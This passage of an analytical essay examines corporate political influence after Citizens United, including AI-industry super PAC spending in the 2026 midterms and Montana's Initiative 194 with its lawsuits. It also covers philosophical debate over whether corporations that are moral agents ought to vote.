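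Not every study agrees. *Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013) used a similar comparison for close special elections, which fill seats that fall vacant between regular elections. Companies that had backed the winners gained between 1.7 and 6.8 per cent of their value relative to those that had backed the losers. Special elections are rare, so a few unusual companies could more easily skew this result, and the broader study deserves more weight. But both studies measure what a company gains when one candidate beats another. If a company has access to whoever wins, that gain will be close to zero however much influence the company has.

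### What changed in the states after 2010

*Citizens United* forced 23 states to drop their bans on independent spending by corporations and left the other states' rules much as they were. Researchers could then compare how the two groups changed, almost as they would in an experiment.

*The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016) found that where the bans had ended, a Republican's chance of winning a seat in a state's lower house rose by about four percentage points, and by ten or more in several states. *After Citizens United* (2020), which used the same change in the law, also found Republican gains. The results fit the expectation that business money would favour the party closer to business, but they don't show that companies got the policies they wanted.

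*Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (Gilens, Patterson and Haines, 2021) compares each state that lost its ban on corporate political spending with a weighted mix of unaffected states that had followed a similar path before 2010. Through 2016, top corporate tax rates in the affected states averaged about 4 per cent lower than the comparison predicted. This is a small change, equivalent to cutting a 7 per cent rate to about 6.7 per cent. The reduction was twice as large in the eight states that had banned spending by corporations but not by unions. Rules on lawsuits also moved in companies' favour, while laws on abortion and guns did not clearly change. This makes it less likely that the states had simply become more conservative overall.

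Cailin Slattery, Alisa Tazhitdinova and Sarah Robinson studied the same ruling in *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy* (2023) and found no statistically significant effect on state tax rates, tax breaks or revenues after ten years. But they also say that the data allow for a moderate effect on corporate tax rates, and a 4 per cent reduction could well be one, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. In *The Impact of Money in Politics on Labor and Capital*, Akey, Babina and colleagues (2022) found that workers' incomes rose in the affected states, apparently because elections there became more competitive. That is hard to reconcile with the fear that companies would use their new freedom at workers' expense.

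Gilens and colleagues suggest that the amount companies spend may matter less than politicians' knowledge that they could spend more. Independent spending by corporations and unions came to only about a fifth of what candidates for state office raised. But if a legislator quietly drops a bill because she expects a million-dollar advertising campaign against her, the company has influenced policy without spending anything, so spending totals understate its influence.

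### AI companies in the 2026 elections

The AI industry tried to build this kind of threat in 2026, mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. According to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single national standard. Its main donors were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million.

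The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with the network on condition that it did not spend the money on elections, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million. AI companies and their backers therefore funded both sides of the debate over how to regulate them.

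The networks' most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, the industry's largest investment in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

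Super PACs can make their record look better by supporting candidates who are sure to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's largest network and the model for the AI groups. Fairshake said it backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

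The November results are weak evidence about the power of money in general. Democrats won control of Congress, so many of the Republicans the industry supported would probably have lost anyway. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of the Democrats' success to anger about data centres. The defeats do suggest that advertising cannot easily save a candidate whom voters associate with something they dislike. They may also make lawmakers less afraid of such spending, and White thinks that much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of them.

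Most of Leading the Future's best-known donors are people, and they can vote. A ban on corporate political spending would leave Andreessen and Horowitz free to spend their own money. The Roosevelt Institute cites a 2025 finding by Tashman and Rice that more than 80 per cent of billionaires' spending on the 2024 elections went through channels that were illegal before *Citizens United*. Some of the influence that critics attribute to corporations therefore belongs to their very rich founders.

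### Governments' dependence on investment

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business would have power over governments even if no company lobbied or donated. In a market economy, companies decide where to build factories and how many people to hire. A government can forbid companies from doing things but cannot order them to invest, so it has to make investment attractive. If companies invest too little, people lose their jobs, tax revenue falls, and voters blame the government. Officials therefore consider what companies want without being asked. Lindblom called this the "privileged position" of business, and political scientists now usually call it structural power.

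Structural power is hard to measure because it can influence policy without leaving a record. Suppose a governor is considering a corporate tax increase while a carmaker decides whether to build a plant with 3,000 jobs in her state or the one next door. She drops the idea. The carmaker has made no threat and filed no lobbying report, and there is no bill for a researcher to study. She may have feared losing the plant or decided the tax was a bad idea, and the evidence would look the same either way.

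Structural power might explain why ending the spending bans changed state taxes so little. If states were already keeping taxes low to attract companies, advertising could not lower them much further. The Cato Institute (2023), summarizing the Slattery study, also suggests that multinational companies may already avoid most state taxes and that the old bans may never have limited corporate influence.

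A company's structural power depends on whether it can credibly go elsewhere, as Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke showed in a 2014 study of the 2008 bank rescues. HSBC earned most of its money outside Britain, so it could refuse the British government's capital. The largest American banks depended on their home market, so the American government could make even the healthy ones accept its terms. Lindblom's argument also applies best to investment that voters would miss, and sometimes they decide they don't want it. On the day that Graham lost in South Carolina, Stan reports, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

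### Whose preferences predict policy

*Testing Theories of American Politics*, a 2014 study by Gilens and Page, looked at who usually gets what they want instead of tracing each kind of influence separately. It covered 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, Gilens and Page recorded the views of middle-income people and of people near the top of the income scale, which major interest groups were for or against it, and whether the government adopted it within four years. They then estimated how well each group's views predicted the outcome when the others' views stayed the same. Affluent people and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had little or none.

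Many newspapers reported Gilens and Page's study as showing that America was an oligarchy, but critics soon found weaknesses in it. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that its statistical model explained very little of the variation in outcomes and could easily miss the influence of average citizens, because their views were so close to those of the affluent. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine proposals in ten. On the 185 proposals where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent. Gilens and Page replied that people who get what they want only because the rich want it too have no real power. That is a fair point about power, but it suggests that the practical harm to the middle class is smaller than the headlines implied.

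The criticisms concern rich people, who can vote, more than companies. These criticisms do less to weaken the finding about business groups, whose positions have little to do with public opinion. That finding is still a correlation, though, and business groups may support proposals that are likely to pass anyway. The study also includes only questions that a pollster thought worth asking, so it would leave out the governor's abandoned tax and most clauses in a tax bill.

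### What a corporation loses by having no vote

A single vote would give a large company almost no influence. If Hobby Lobby could vote in Oklahoma, where it has its headquarters, its ballot would be one of more than a million, and no senator would notice it. But the company can hire a lobbyist whom a senator's staff will meet. Even if the true return on lobbying is a small fraction of what Chen and colleagues estimated, a company would lose influence by giving up lobbying for a vote.

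Having no vote matters more because no corporation has one, so companies cannot form a bloc that politicians must win over, as pensioners or farmers can. They have to persuade voters, or officials who will later need votes, and evidence from Congress suggests that a member's party and district matter far more than corporate gifts. Lacking a vote seriously limits companies when voters care about an issue and dislike what the companies want, as they did with data centres in 2026. It limits them much less on issues like the 2004 tax holiday, which saved companies billions and which few voters had probably heard of by the next election.

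## Montana's Initiative 194: withdrawing the power to spend on politics

On 3 November 2026, Montana's voters approved Initiative 194, which takes away corporations' power to spend money on elections. With 97 per cent of the vote counted two days later, it led by 65 per cent to 34, as Mabie reports in *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026). Donald Trump had won the state by nearly 20 points in 2024, according to Political Wire's *Montana Tests a Novel Way Around Citizens United* (2026), so the measure must have appealed to many Republicans. Its sponsors argue that it only changes what a corporation is, and so does not restrict anyone's speech.

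### From the copper law to the Montana Plan

Montana banned corporate spending on elections for a century. Voters passed the ban by initiative in 1912, with 76 per cent in favour, out of anger at the political power of the Amalgamated Copper mining company. The Supreme Court struck it down in 2012 in *American Tradition Partnership v. Bullock* because it conflicted with *Citizens United*, as Osmonbekov recounts in *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative* (2026). Ballotpedia reports that Steve Bullock, who had defended the old law as attorney general, later became governor and endorsed Initiative 194.

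Tom Moore, a senior fellow at the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, devised the legal theory behind the new law. Jeff Mangan, a former state official who had overseen campaign rules, founded the Transparent Election Initiative to put the law on the ballot.

The initiative's supporters first proposed an amendment to the state constitution in 2025. According to KPAX's *Supporters submit proposed ballot measure to cut off corporate political spending*, it would have withdrawn all of every corporation's powers and granted back only those needed for its lawful purposes. The Montana Supreme Court's *Opinion and Order* (2026) kept the amendment off the ballot in January 2026. Montana's constitution requires a separate vote on each amendment, and the court found that this one made at least two changes. A voter might want to stop corporations from spending on elections without changing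 their other powers (Daily Inter Lake, 2026).

The sponsors then proposed an ordinary statute, Initiative 194. Montana Public Radio's *State Supreme Court dismisses challenge to 'dark money' initiative* (2026) reports that the Montana Chamber of Commerce, the Montana Mining Association and other industry groups sued to block it. The state's justices unanimously dismissed the case. News From The States reports that they called it "disfavored" to review an initiative's constitutionality before the vote, so they did not decide whether the measure is lawful.

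### What the law covers

I-194 applies to every "artificial person", meaning any entity that owes its existence, legal status or limited liability to Montana law. That includes businesses, non-profits, unions (TriplePundit, *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out*, 2026), partnerships, trade associations and many trusts. The full text is in the Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)*.

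An artificial person may not give money or anything else of value to support or oppose a candidate, a party, a political committee or a ballot question. This ban goes further than the federal ban on corporate gifts to candidates, because it also covers independent advertisements and ballot questions. It also applies to spending on candidates for Congress, although the federal campaign statute expressly overrides state law on federal elections.

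The law exempts public bodies and humans who act for themselves. It also exempts genuine news, commentary and editorials, unless a party, committee or candidate owns or controls the publisher. Political committees may also keep spending, so a company's shareholders and employees can pool their own money in one. The company itself cannot give the committee anything, apparently not even free office space.

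The law does not cover lobbying. A mining company barred from buying an advertisement about a ballot measure can still pay someone to discuss a tax bill with legislators in Helena, and lobbying is probably more effective than advertising. The law also leaves rich individuals free to spend on politics. Opponents emphasized this during the campaign, and Moore told Osmonbekov that the law would not stop Elon Musk from writing a large cheque. Moore expects it to stop donors from hiding behind non-profits, which can pass money to a political committee without revealing who gave it.

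Local organisations worried about their own, smaller spending. In 2025 the Chamber of Commerce in Kalispell, in north-west Montana, helped the public schools pass their first high school levy in nearly two decades. Its president, Lorraine Clarno, told Thomas (2026) that the initiative put such work at risk. The initiative's proponents disputed this. The text would probably allow the chamber to publish neutral facts about a levy, but it appears to prohibit the chamber from paying for a leaflet that urges people to vote for one.

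A forbidden payment is void from the start, and the artificial person that made it forfeits all its "charter privileges", including limited liability and perpetual existence. Suppose a family restaurant, set up as a company, spends $500 on an advertisement for a candidate for sheriff. If a customer then sues over food poisoning, the family may have to pay out of its own savings. A company forfeits the same privileges whether it spends $500 or $10 million. To recover them, it must give up an amount equal to what it spent, certify that it will comply in future, and meet any further conditions the state sets. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

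### Powers in place of rights

A state creates a corporation by granting it a charter, and state law determines what the corporation may do. In the nineteenth century the list of a company's powers was often short, and courts treated anything outside it as *ultra vires*, or beyond the company's powers. A company chartered to run a railway might be unable to enforce a contract to run a hotel. Legislatures later replaced these lists with general grants of whatever powers are "necessary or convenient" to a company's purposes, and people came to assume that these included political spending.

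Initiative 194 keeps the general grant of powers but excludes "political spending power" from it. According to its sponsors, a company that buys a campaign advertisement after January will have attempted something it has no legal capacity to do, rather than broken a rule about speech. "It's not regulation; it's redefinition," Moore told Osmonbekov. Companies also have no legal capacity to marry, and nobody regards that as a restriction on their freedom.

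The theory fits Montana's own corporations, which Montana created, better than a Delaware company, whose powers came from Delaware. But the law also applies to out-of-state companies that do business or hold property in Montana, and it counts any outside entity that pays for political spending in the state, even indirectly, as doing business there. A Texas oil company with no office, customers or land in Montana would therefore come under the law if it bought one political advertisement on a Billings television station.

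For companies from other states, the law works much more like an ordinary ban. A company can forfeit only the privileges that Montana grants, so the Texan company would keep its limited liability under Texas law and might have nothing in Montana to forfeit. It is also hard to see how Montana can redefine a company that another state's law defined. The attorney general could still ask a court to order the company to stop spending on politics.

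### What *Dartmouth College* decided

The sponsors' theory goes back to Chief Justice John Marshall's opinion in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the classic source of concession theory. Initiative 194 puts into statute Marshall's principle that a corporation "possesses only those properties which the charter of its creation confers upon it".

But the state lost the Dartmouth College case. King George III had granted the college its charter in 1769. In 1816 New Hampshire's legislature tried to turn it into a state-supervised university by enlarging the board of trustees and letting the state fill the new seats. The old trustees sued. Marshall held that the charter was a contract and that the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts, so a legislature that created a corporation could not then rewrite its charter as it pleased.

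Justice Joseph Story wrote in a separate opinion that if a state reserved the right to amend a charter when it granted one, a later amendment would not break the contract. States soon began to include such reservations in their laws. Initiative 194 relies on the same principle in its finding that every artificial person in Montana has accepted its status subject to the state's continuing authority to define its powers. This probably defeats any objection based on contract, but the change could still violate another part of the Constitution, because a state cannot reserve a power it never had.

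Marshall also wrote that immortality gives a corporation no more political power than it would give a human, and that a corporation takes no part in governing the country unless the state created it for that purpose. He was explaining why a college was not a branch of government that legislators could reorganise. The passage is still an early statement of the difference between a legal person and a member of the demos, though Marshall did not address whether a corporation may try to persuade the people who govern.

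### Whether a state can make silence the price of a charter

The main objection comes from the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. Under this doctrine, a government may not require someone to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even when it could refuse the benefit altogether. For example, an Illinois school board did not have to employ Marvin Pickering as a teacher, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1968 that the board violated his freedom of speech when it dismissed him for writing to a newspaper about how the board raised and spent money.

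Courts developed the doctrine partly in disputes over companies from other states. Arkansas used to revoke the licence of any outside company that took a lawsuit to a federal court. The state did not have to license those companies, but in *Terral v. Burke Construction Co.* (1922) the Supreme Court held that it could not make them give up access to the federal courts in return for a licence. In *Citizens United*, Justice Kennedy reasoned similarly that a state cannot make corporations give up First Amendment rights in return for advantages such as limited liability. Bradley Smith, a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission, told Osmonbekov that the Montana law will fail for this reason, saying the Court "isn't engaged in a semantic game".

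Moore answers that nobody is giving anything up. In an interview for Reason's *Hawaii's end run around 'Citizens United' faces a First Amendment roadblock* (2026), he argued that each corporate right "attaches to some kind of power" from the state, and that the Court in *Citizens United* wrongly assumed the states would never change those powers. He says no court has ever held that a state must grant corporations the power to spend on politics.

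Moore has a point about *Citizens United*. That case concerned an Act of Congress, and Congress had not chartered the company, so federal lawyers could hardly have argued that it lacked the power to speak. But the Court had already considered a theory close to Moore's in *Bellotti*, the 1978 case about a bank and a referendum. Massachusetts argued that corporations have only the rights the state grants them. Justice Powell noted that even the state's highest court had thought this too extreme to reconcile with earlier decisions. Only Justice William Rehnquist was sympathetic. In a dissent that no other justice joined, he drew on *Dartmouth College* to make nearly the same argument as Montana. He accepted that a business needs property rights to do what the state created it to do, but doubted that it needs political speech.

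The penalties also make the reply harder to believe. If a company had no capacity to buy a campaign advertisement, declaring the purchase void would be enough. Initiative 194 also strips the company of limited liability until it promises not to do it again, and describes the absence of the spending power as a "condition" of legal status, which is the language of a bargain. The missing power also depends on the message. A bakery may buy a full page in the local paper to praise its bread but not to praise a candidate, although the contract with the newspaper is otherwise the same.

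If a corporation has only the powers a state chooses to grant, as Moore's theory holds, a state could withhold much more than election spending. Montana's law exempts news organisations, but a later legislature could withdraw that exemption. In the 1950s Alabama tried to expel the NAACP, a civil rights organisation chartered in New York, for failing to register as an outside corporation, and demanded its membership lists. In 1958 the Supreme Court let the NAACP rely on its members' rights and refused to make it hand over the lists. Owen Yeates, a lawyer challenging Hawaii's version of the law, cites the case to show that corporations are groups through which individuals exercise their own rights. On Moore's theory, Alabama might have had more success by declaring that outside associations had no power to campaign against segregation. Moore's supporters could fairly reply that Montana's law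 treats all opinions alike, which such a declaration would not have done. But that reply relies on the First Amendment to limit how states define corporations, and if the amendment limits that, it may also protect election spending.

### Whether the right was Montana's to take back

A state can take away from corporations only what it gave them. Montana gave its corporations limited liability, so it could presumably repeal it for all of them at any time. Whether it can also take away their right to political speech depends on whether that right came from the state.

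Under concession theory, the state can withdraw a corporation's right to spend on politics. Under association theory, the right belongs to the people in the company. Montana can answer that Initiative 194 leaves them free to spend as individuals or through a political committee, but Kennedy's holding that a committee is no substitute for the corporation weakens that answer. The listener argument is an even stronger objection, because voters lose the same information whether the state forbids an advertisement or defines the company as unable to buy it.

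Montana therefore seems likely to lose under existing law, at least over independent spending, unless the Supreme Court changes its mind about *Citizens United*. The Court's six-to-three decision in June 2026 to remove limits on party spending suggests it won't soon. This is less certain than it would be for an ordinary ban, because no court has yet ruled on a law written this way.

### The lawsuits

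Several conservative non-profits and the Montana Republican Party's central committee filed the first challenge, *Frontier Institute v. Knudsen*, at 11.15 on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result. They asked a federal court to block the law. They say that it violates freedom of speech, assembly and the press, and that its terms are too vague for them to know what they may do. As Winger explains in *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative* (2026), the party isn't a corporation, but it says it will lose corporate money it uses to support candidates. The case went to Judge William Mercer, whom Trump appointed.

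Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, would normally defend the law. On 16 November he announced that he would not, because he thinks it infringes free speech, according to O'Neil's *Knudsen won’t defend I-194’s constitutionality* (2026). XL Country 100.7's *Should Montana's Attorney General Defend Laws Voters Approve?* (2026) notes that more than 300,000 people had voted for the initiative, which also makes the attorney general responsible for enforcing it. O’Brien's *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban* (2026) reports that the Transparent Election Initiative has asked to defend the law in his place.

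Even if Judge Mercer agrees, the group may not be able to appeal. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), California's officials had declined to defend a voter initiative banning same-sex marriage, and the Supreme Court held that its sponsors had no standing to appeal without them. Moore told Montana Free Press that he could imagine the Montana case reaching the Supreme Court. But if Mercer strikes the law down and no state official appeals, the case could end with his ruling.

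Hawaii may provide the test instead. It became the first state to adopt the approach when its governor signed a similar law, Act 11, on 14 May 2026. The *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), from a group that supports the law, describes two federal lawsuits against it, one filed in June by the Grassroot Institute of Hawaii, a think tank, and the other in September by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Judge Leslie Kobayashi has both cases and had not ruled on either request to suspend the law by mid-November. The matter is less urgent than in Montana because Act 11 does not take effect until 1 July 2027. Supporters elsewhere are copying the wording. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Limits on Political Spending by Artificial Persons* (2026) contains a nearly identical proposal, filed in March, and Moore says that leaders in dozens of states have shown interest.

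Hawaii's lawyers have so far defended Act 11, opposing the Chamber's request and asking the judge to dismiss the Grassroot Institute's case. But Attorney General Anne Lopez leaves office in December. In *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, Fukumoto (2026) urges state senators to ask the governor's nominee, Matthew Dvonch, whether he will continue the defense. If he declined, both states' laws could fall without any appeals court deciding whether a state can eliminate corporations' political speech by redefining their powers.

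## Whether corporations ought to vote if they are moral agents

Neither side in the Montana dispute argues that corporations should vote, but the many philosophers who believe that some corporations are moral agents may be committed to that conclusion. A moral agent can judge what it ought to do, act on that judgement, and deserve blame when it fails. In 2018 John Hasnas of Georgetown University argued that anyone who believes some corporations are moral agents must also accept that those corporations have a right to vote.

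Disasters can result from many small decisions, none of them bad enough to make one person responsible for the whole. If only individuals can be guilty, some of the blame may belong to nobody, which helps explain why people want to blame corporations. In 2012, for example, BP agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter over the deaths of eleven workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Sepinwall (2015) describes a dilemma in *Denying Corporate Rights and Punishing Corporate Wrongs*. If corporations are not moral agents, we cannot blame them for their wrongs, but if they are, we may have to recognise that they have moral rights too. The business ethicist Thomas Donaldson tried to avoid both results by arguing that corporations are moral agents but not moral persons, so they bear responsibility without having all of a person's rights. Sepinwall thinks this strategy fails as philosophers have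 developed it. Hasnas makes a similar case about the right to vote.

### Hasnas's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a liberal democracy, everyone who is subject to the law has a right to vote.
2. Within a state's jurisdiction, anyone who has autonomy, normative judgement and self-control is subject to the law.
3. Some corporations have autonomy, normative judgement and self-control.
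4. Those corporations therefore have a right to vote.

The first premise is the all-subjected principle, which Hasnas attributes to most liberal political theorists. It has obvious exceptions in practice, such as foreign residents and, in many American states, people who have served a prison sentence. Hasnas answers that these exclusions are doubtful. Many American states once let foreign residents vote, and he thinks anti-immigrant prejudice often motivated the later bans.

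The second premise is about who can follow a law. A dog cannot, but anyone with these three capacities can understand a rule, decide whether to comply, and act on that decision.

Hasnas takes the third premise from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who set out these capacities in 2007 as the requirements for moral responsibility. An autonomous corporation makes its own decisions, which are not just those of the people in it. Normative judgement is the ability to judge some options better or worse than others, and self-control is the ability to act on those judgements. Pettit gives the example of a small robot that rolls around a table, finds fallen cylinders and stands them up. He counts it as an agent because it has a goal and acts on what its sensors detect, but it is not a moral agent because it cannot consider whether the cylinders ought to be upright.

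Hasnas means the argument to challenge the theory of corporate moral agency by showing a paradox in it, not to propose that companies be registered as voters. He doesn't defend the third premise, and says only what follows if it is true. Elsewhere he has argued that treating corporations as morally responsible is bad for the individual members of society. A reader who finds corporate voting absurd can conclude that corporations are not moral agents. But someone who is sure that BP deserved its conviction could just as logically accept that corporations ought to vote.

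Hasnas also holds that a right to vote includes a right to express political opinions, so a corporation that ought to vote ought to be free to campaign. Justice Stevens reasoned the opposite way in *Citizens United*. He thought corporate voting was absurd and used that to attack the majority's rule on speech. Hasnas (2017) takes up the speech question separately in *Does Corporate Moral Agency Entail Corporate Freedom of Speech?*, starting from the critics' complaint that corporations are not speakers with viewpoints of their own.

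### How a group can disagree with its members

The word "autonomy" in the third premise needs the most defence, because a corporation does nothing unless some human acts for it. Pettit's defence starts from a puzzle about voting, which his *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) illustrates with three judges who must decide whether a defendant should have a new trial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess.

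| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | New trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not, because two of the three judges want a new trial while a majority rejects each of the two grounds for one. If the panel votes on the outcome, it will order a new trial that it cannot justify. If it votes on each ground and applies the law to the results, it will refuse a new trial, contrary to the judgement of two of its three members.

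The difference can be greater still. The philosopher David Copp imagines a university committee whose rules grant tenure, or permanent employment, to anyone who is excellent in teaching, scholarship and service. Each of its three members thinks the candidate falls short in just one area, a different one for each member. The candidate then wins two votes to one on each criterion but loses three to nothing on tenure. Copp argues that if the committee refuses tenure, it breaks the university's rules, even though every member has voted sincerely.

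Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this is a general problem. When the questions before a group are logically connected in this way, no voting rule can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of views from each member, give each member equal weight, settle every question by the same method using only the members' views on that question, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. A group that wants to be consistent has to give up one of the other requirements, usually by letting its answers to some questions determine its answers to others, whatever the members think of those.

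Companies face the same problem over time. Suppose two of a company's three directors vote in March not to borrow more money, and a different two vote in June to build a warehouse. By September the company can pay for the warehouse only by cutting its dividend, and two directors oppose that. One of them never wanted the warehouse, and the other would have borrowed. If the company keeps to its earlier decisions, it must cut the dividend despite their opposition. Banks and suppliers can rely on a company only if it keeps to its decisions fairly regularly, so it has good reason to treat them as binding. Pettit thinks an organisation that does so has a mind of its own.

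The examples show something less than full moral agency. The panel's verdict can differ from what most judges think about the new trial, but it still depends entirely on what the three judges wrote down about the evidence and the confession, so a spreadsheet could work it out. The examples also don't show that the panel understands, as the judges do, what a forced confession is or why it matters. List and Pettit would reply that a company can put ethical questions on its board's agenda, answer them, and use audits and penalties to make its staff follow the answers, and that nothing more is needed. Whether they are right depends on what an agent has to be, and Beckman's readings of "person", discussed below, differ on the same point.

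Hasnas limits his conclusion to corporations that work this way. Many are legal shells controlled by one person or by a few people who want the same things, and he would give those no vote. Mary Inc., the vet's one-person company, would fail his test. Hobby Lobby might fail too, if its decisions simply follow the shared wishes of the Greens.

### Silver's reply and Rawls's principle

The philosopher Kenneth Silver answered Hasnas in 2018. According to his abstract on PhilPeople, he finds problems in the appeal to liberal political theory and argues that nobody has to accept the view of voting that Hasnas actually endorses. People who believe in corporate moral agency could then keep their theory and reject the first premise.

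In *Corporations and Voting*, Hasnas (2018) replies that Silver attributed two theories to him that he doesn't hold. One is political scientist Robert Dahl's Principle of Affected Interests, a form of the all-affected principle. The other is social contract theory, which derives a state's authority from an agreement among the people it governs. Hasnas says he relies only on philosopher John Rawls's principle of equal participation, which he reads as giving the vote to those who are subject to the law. He accepts that any criticism Silver makes of that principle is relevant.

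This reply makes Hasnas's position easier to defend, because Rawls's principle gives no vote to foreign businesses that American law affects but does not bind. Hasnas also does not have to explain how a corporation could have been party to a social contract.

But the argument depends on whether Rawls's principle covers corporations. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls stated it for "citizens", who are to have an equal right to take part in making the laws they must obey. He thought of citizens as having a sense of justice and a conception of their own good. A company that meets Pettit's requirements may have something like a sense of justice. It is harder to say that it has a good of its own, because its shareholders do it no injustice if they change its purpose or wind it up when it stops being useful to them. Rawls did write in a 1958 essay that "person" might sometimes refer to business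 firms, churches or teams, though he gave priority to the case of human individuals.

Other uses of Rawls point away from corporate voting. Studniberg (2019), in *Representing People and Not Interests*, draws on him to argue that Canada's constitution should guarantee "one person, one vote". The title's distinction between people and interests suggests a reply to Hasnas. A mining company is an important interest in Montana, but a legislature could represent that interest through the votes of miners, managers and shareholders without counting the company as another person.

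Hasnas's premises also apply to much more than companies. Trade unions, churches, universities and political parties have procedures for reaching collective decisions and must obey the law. Pettit (2023) counts even states as group agents. The city council of Billings debates what the city ought to do, and the city is subject to Montana law, so on these premises it seems entitled to vote for the state's governor alongside its residents. Hasnas could accept this, since he is trying to show that the theory of corporate agency has strange results. Anyone who wants to keep the theory has a further reason to doubt that being an agent subject to the law is enough to entitle something to a vote.

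### Four meanings of "person"

The political theorist Ludvig Beckman, also writing in 2018, starts from a version of the all-subjected principle in which only persons who are subject to the law can belong to the demos. Steven Gerencser had made a case for corporations in 2005 on the other main principle, the all-affected one, but Beckman doubts that the choice between the two changes the result. Corporations are plainly subject to the law, so their claim depends on whether they are persons in the relevant sense. Beckman distinguishes four senses. The table gives his answers for corporations and shows the results of the same tests for a newborn and for New Zealand's Whanganui River.

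| What "person" means | Corporation | Newborn | Whanganui River |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legal person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A being that is sentient or aware of itself | No | Yes | No |
| A moral agent, where agency is an inner substance | No | No | No |
| A moral agent, where agency is a matter of performance | Yes, if it behaves like one | No | No |

If legal status is all that matters, corporations qualify for the vote. A possible objection is that they are legal persons only to a reduced degree, since they lack some of the rights of adult humans. Beckman replies that it matters why their status is reduced. Children have a reduced status because they are not yet competent to manage their affairs, which is also why they cannot vote. This reason does not apply to companies, which can gather information and make decisions.

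But a test of legal status would wrongly let legislatures decide who is eligible to elect them, since they decide what counts as a legal person. Gerencser objected that states had justified keeping minorities from voting by denying them legal standing, and that this test might excuse those states. Beckman doubts the history, since enslaved people in the American South had some legal standing, and he thinks the evil of slavery lay in denying them equal and fundamental rights. Even if he is right about the past, legal status has little to do with being able to vote, as the example of the river shows.

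Requiring sentience, the capacity to feel, would exclude corporations on almost every view. Beckman observes that McDonald's is neither sad nor happy. Silver is one of the few who disagree. His 2019 article examines five accounts of what makes something worthy of moral consideration, and argues that people who believe in corporate agency should think corporations meet all five, including those that require experiences. At the least, he says, we are not in a position to know that corporations have no experiences. Some philosophers credit a company with beliefs because it functions as a believer does, and Silver's reasoning puts some pressure on them to explain why it could not have feelings for the same reason. But we seem able to explain a company's behaviour by the feelings of its staff and owners, without giving the company any of its own.

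Sentience alone cannot be the test for voting, because infants are sentient and some animals probably are too. Excluding infants requires adding moral agency to the test, which Beckman finds can be understood in two ways. On the first, a moral agent must contain whatever inner substance agency consists of, and corporations lack it. On the second, which List and Pettit defend, a moral agent is anything organised so that it can perform as moral agents do. This second view counts corporations as moral agents if their procedures work well enough, and perhaps some AI systems too.

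List and Pettit have the stronger argument if the inner substance is something like a soul, which nobody can detect in a human either. But if it is consciousness, requiring it means requiring both sentience and the ability to perform as a moral agent. That combination deserves more attention than Beckman gives it. It admits nearly all adult humans and excludes infants, rivers and companies, much as most democracies do now. Each requirement also has a reason behind it, since a being that can feel has a stake in how the state treats it, and one that can perform as a moral agent can use a vote responsibly.

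Beckman does not conclude that corporations should vote, even on the two readings that admit them, because he treats personhood and subjection to law as necessary conditions for membership that may not be sufficient. A taxi driver needs a driving licence, but a city can also require a clean criminal record. Similarly, a legislature might have good grounds to refuse the vote to a corporation that meets both of Beckman's conditions. Hasnas treats meeting the conditions as enough to establish the right to vote. Beckman thinks this mistakes what such principles are for, because one also has to ask what moral purposes democracy serves and whether giving corporations the vote would serve them.

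### Whether a corporate vote would be good for anyone

Adina Preda's view provides one such ground. She holds that a moral right must protect a morally important interest of its holder. As *Why Moral Rights of Free Speech for Business Corporations Cannot Be Justified* reports, she accepted in 2012 that corporations have a thin form of agency and that this makes them capable of holding rights. But she added that it doesn't follow that they have any. On her view, Hasnas would have to name a morally important interest of corporations that a vote would protect.

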